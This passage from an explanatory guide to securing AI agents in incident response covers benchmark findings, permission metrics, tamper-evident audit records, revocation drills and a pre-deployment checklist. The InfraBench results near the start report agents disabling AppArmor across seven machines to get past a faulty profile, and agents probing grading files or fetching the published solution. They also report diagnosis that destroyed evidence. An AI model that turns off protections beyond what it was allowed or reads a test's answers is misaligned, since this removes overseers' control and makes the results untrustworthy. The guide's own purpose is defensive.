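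InfraBench also has a language model review the recorded commands after a run for dangerous actions, such as deleting files or disabling protections. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Two of these disabled AppArmor, a host protection, across a seven-machine deployment to get past one faulty profile. The audit doesn't block commands, and Gao and colleagues caution that a missing flag doesn't show that a command was safe. Logs were available for 515 of the 648 scheduled runs, and for only one of 36 runs for one model.

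Of the 27 flagged commands, 22 probed the test itself, which the agents' permissions allowed. Most listed the grading files or the tests, one agent ran the grading script, and another fetched the published solution twice. The shop should keep its expected answers and fault-injection tools where its agents can't reach them. SREGym, for example, hides its fault injectors behind a proxy.

In the database task, opening the damaged database before copying its recovery log could erase the evidence needed for the repair. This kind of destructive diagnosis affected 13 of the 18 combinations. An operation that seems only to read data can change it, which is another reason for the shop's readers to search stored copies.

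Neither benchmark plants hostile text, gives agents narrow roles or counts refusals. *SRE-Marathon* comes closer because it counts every call that changes the system toward an intervention-risk score, and its guarded tools require the agent to name an incident it has already reported. Reads don't affect that score, so an agent could read every secret in the cluster without losing points.

### Measures to track

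The field has no agreed criteria for judging an agent's permissions. Surapani and colleagues propose that a benchmark should measure at least nine things:

- whether the record of who delegated to whom survives every hand-off
- whether authority narrows at each hand-off
- whether the system rejects authority that is out of date, too wide or from another task
- whether it stops confused deputies
- whether it notices when an agent combines permitted data to learn more than its task needs
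- whether the audit record is complete enough to reconstruct what happened
- how often it refuses legitimate calls
- how much delay the checks add
- whether it holds up against an attacker who adapts

The proposed benchmark has five sketched test scenarios but hasn't been built. The proposal's strongest point is about refusals of legitimate calls, which studies almost always omit. A system that refuses every call stops every attack but is useless, so a figure for blocked attacks means little without one for blocked legitimate calls.

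For day-to-day use, the shop can track five measures:

| Measure | How to count it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions granted but unused | Compare roles and gateway rules with the calls made in the last 90 days | A permission that no incident needed |
| Refused calls | Count them by agent and operation | A sudden rise, which may mean planted text or a broken tool |
| Wrongly refused calls | A person reviews refusals and marks those the job needed | A limit that is too tight |
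| Time to recovery | From the alert until response times and queues are acceptable | Slower recovery after a scope change, for the same kind of fault |
| Actions traceable to one agent | Divide agents' changes whose record names one agent by all agents' changes | Anything below 100% |

The wrong-refusal rate is the share of legitimate calls that the gateway refuses. Suppose the agents made 400 legitimate calls last month and the gateway refused eight of them, so the rate is 2%. If the gateway also correctly refused 12 other calls, eight of its 20 refusals, or 40%, were mistakes. That percentage shows how often a reviewer of refusals will find a mistake, but it greatly overstates how often the limits block legitimate calls.

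A low number of refused calls can also be misleading. If the log reader has a shared key that can restart checkout, its restart calls won't be refused, and the count will stay at zero.

### Records that identify the agent

Kubernetes can record each request and the account that made it, but only if an administrator configures the audit log. If each agent has its own account, the log shows which agent acted. Many organisations don't give agents separate accounts. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports a survey by Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security software. In the survey, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or personal tokens, and 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

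Another survey supports this. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that 84% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio sponsored the survey, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, and it sells software that contains breaches, so it gains if companies worry about their controls. The gap is still informative because the same people answered both questions, and the more specific question produced a much lower figure. If a reviewer asks only whether a team has visibility, the team will probably say yes.

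The Kubernetes log shows which account patched checkout, but not why. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the software around the model write a fuller record at each step and keep it in a store that the agent can't change. Existing agent logs often lack the basics. In one study they cite, which replayed past runs through a monitor, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. For the shop's rollback, a record could look like this:

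```
time        14:21:07
agent       remediation-agent
asked by    coordinator
authority   approval 88, use 1 of 1, incident 4127
call        roll back checkout, release 47 -> 46
evidence    metrics-12, changes-3
decision    allowed, rule "approved rollback"
previous    hash of the record before this one
```

Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so deleting or editing a record breaks the chain. The use count shows whether an agent tried to use one approval twice. Shah and Kathrotia note that the design doesn't cover actions that bypass the recording software, or an operator who can rewrite the whole store. The shop can catch some bypasses by comparing these records with the Kubernetes audit log. A change that appears only in the Kubernetes log was made through a route the shop doesn't know about.

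The records also need protection because they can contain customers' details and show an attacker how the system works. The shop can store each finding's number instead of its text and limit who may read the findings.

### Owners, expiry and revocation

Each agent needs a named owner. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that the business leader who approved an agent's use should answer for its results, and the security chief should answer for what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. At the shop, the head of the checkout team could own all five agents. Keeping a list of agents also matters. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 82% of organisations had, in the past year, discovered agents they didn't know about.

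The owner reviews unused permissions every three months. An unused permission may still be necessary. For example, the remediation agent might not scale checkout for a year and then need to during a sale. For a permission like that, the owner can replace standing access with access on approval. Every permission should have an end date, so that it lapses if nobody renews it. Kubernetes role bindings don't expire on their own, so a scheduled job has to delete them after their end date. The job should warn the owner two weeks ahead and never delete a binding while an incident is open.

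The shop also needs a way to cut off one agent without stopping the response. Palo Alto Networks found that organisations took 2.5 days on average to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys and pipeline secrets, partly because other services can depend on them. If the five agents shared one key, revoking it would stop all of them. With separate accounts, an engineer who suspects the log reader can remove its role binding and block its token at the gateway. Its account remains, so the audit log still identifies it.

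The response can continue in each case:

- Without the log reader, the coordinator still has metrics and release history, which are enough to support a rollback in the leaking-cache incident.
- Without the remediation agent, an engineer makes the change using the readers' findings.
- Without the coordinator, engineers read the three reports directly.

The trusted program finishes or reverses any change in progress, and the engineer cancels the agent's open approvals and any tokens issued from its original token. The team should practise this during a test incident and time it, aiming to finish within minutes.

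### A reviewer's checklist

Surapani and colleagues turn their proposals into eight questions to answer before deployment, with evidence for each answer, such as a policy file, a log extract or a test result. They expect most deployments to fail two of the questions: whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its intentions, and whether two permitted tools can together reveal more than the task requires. The checklist below adapts their questions to the shop and adds further tests.

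| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does each agent have its own credential? | The list of accounts and one audit entry from each |
| Do the production APIs enforce the table? | The latest run, with nine calls allowed and 51 refused |
| Can the log reader restart checkout by any other route? | A refusal for each route, and a search from inside its pod |
| Did the tests run after the last change? | Dates of the last test and of the last change to roles, tools or software |
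| What happens when logs contain planted text? | Results from the copy of production, with the number of trials and of different texts |
| Does any permission depend on what a model reports? | The rule for each change and the stored findings it requires |
| Could two permitted tools together reveal too much? | A list of what each agent can read and where it can send data |
| How often do the limits block legitimate work? | Reviewed refusals, divided by legitimate calls |
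| Can someone trace a change to an agent, an approval and its evidence? | One real change, traced while the reviewer watches |
| Does access end when the incident closes? | The refusals from the same tokens afterwards |
| Who owns each agent, and when do its permissions expire? | Names, end dates and the last review |
| Can the team cut off one agent during an incident? | The date and duration of the last drill |
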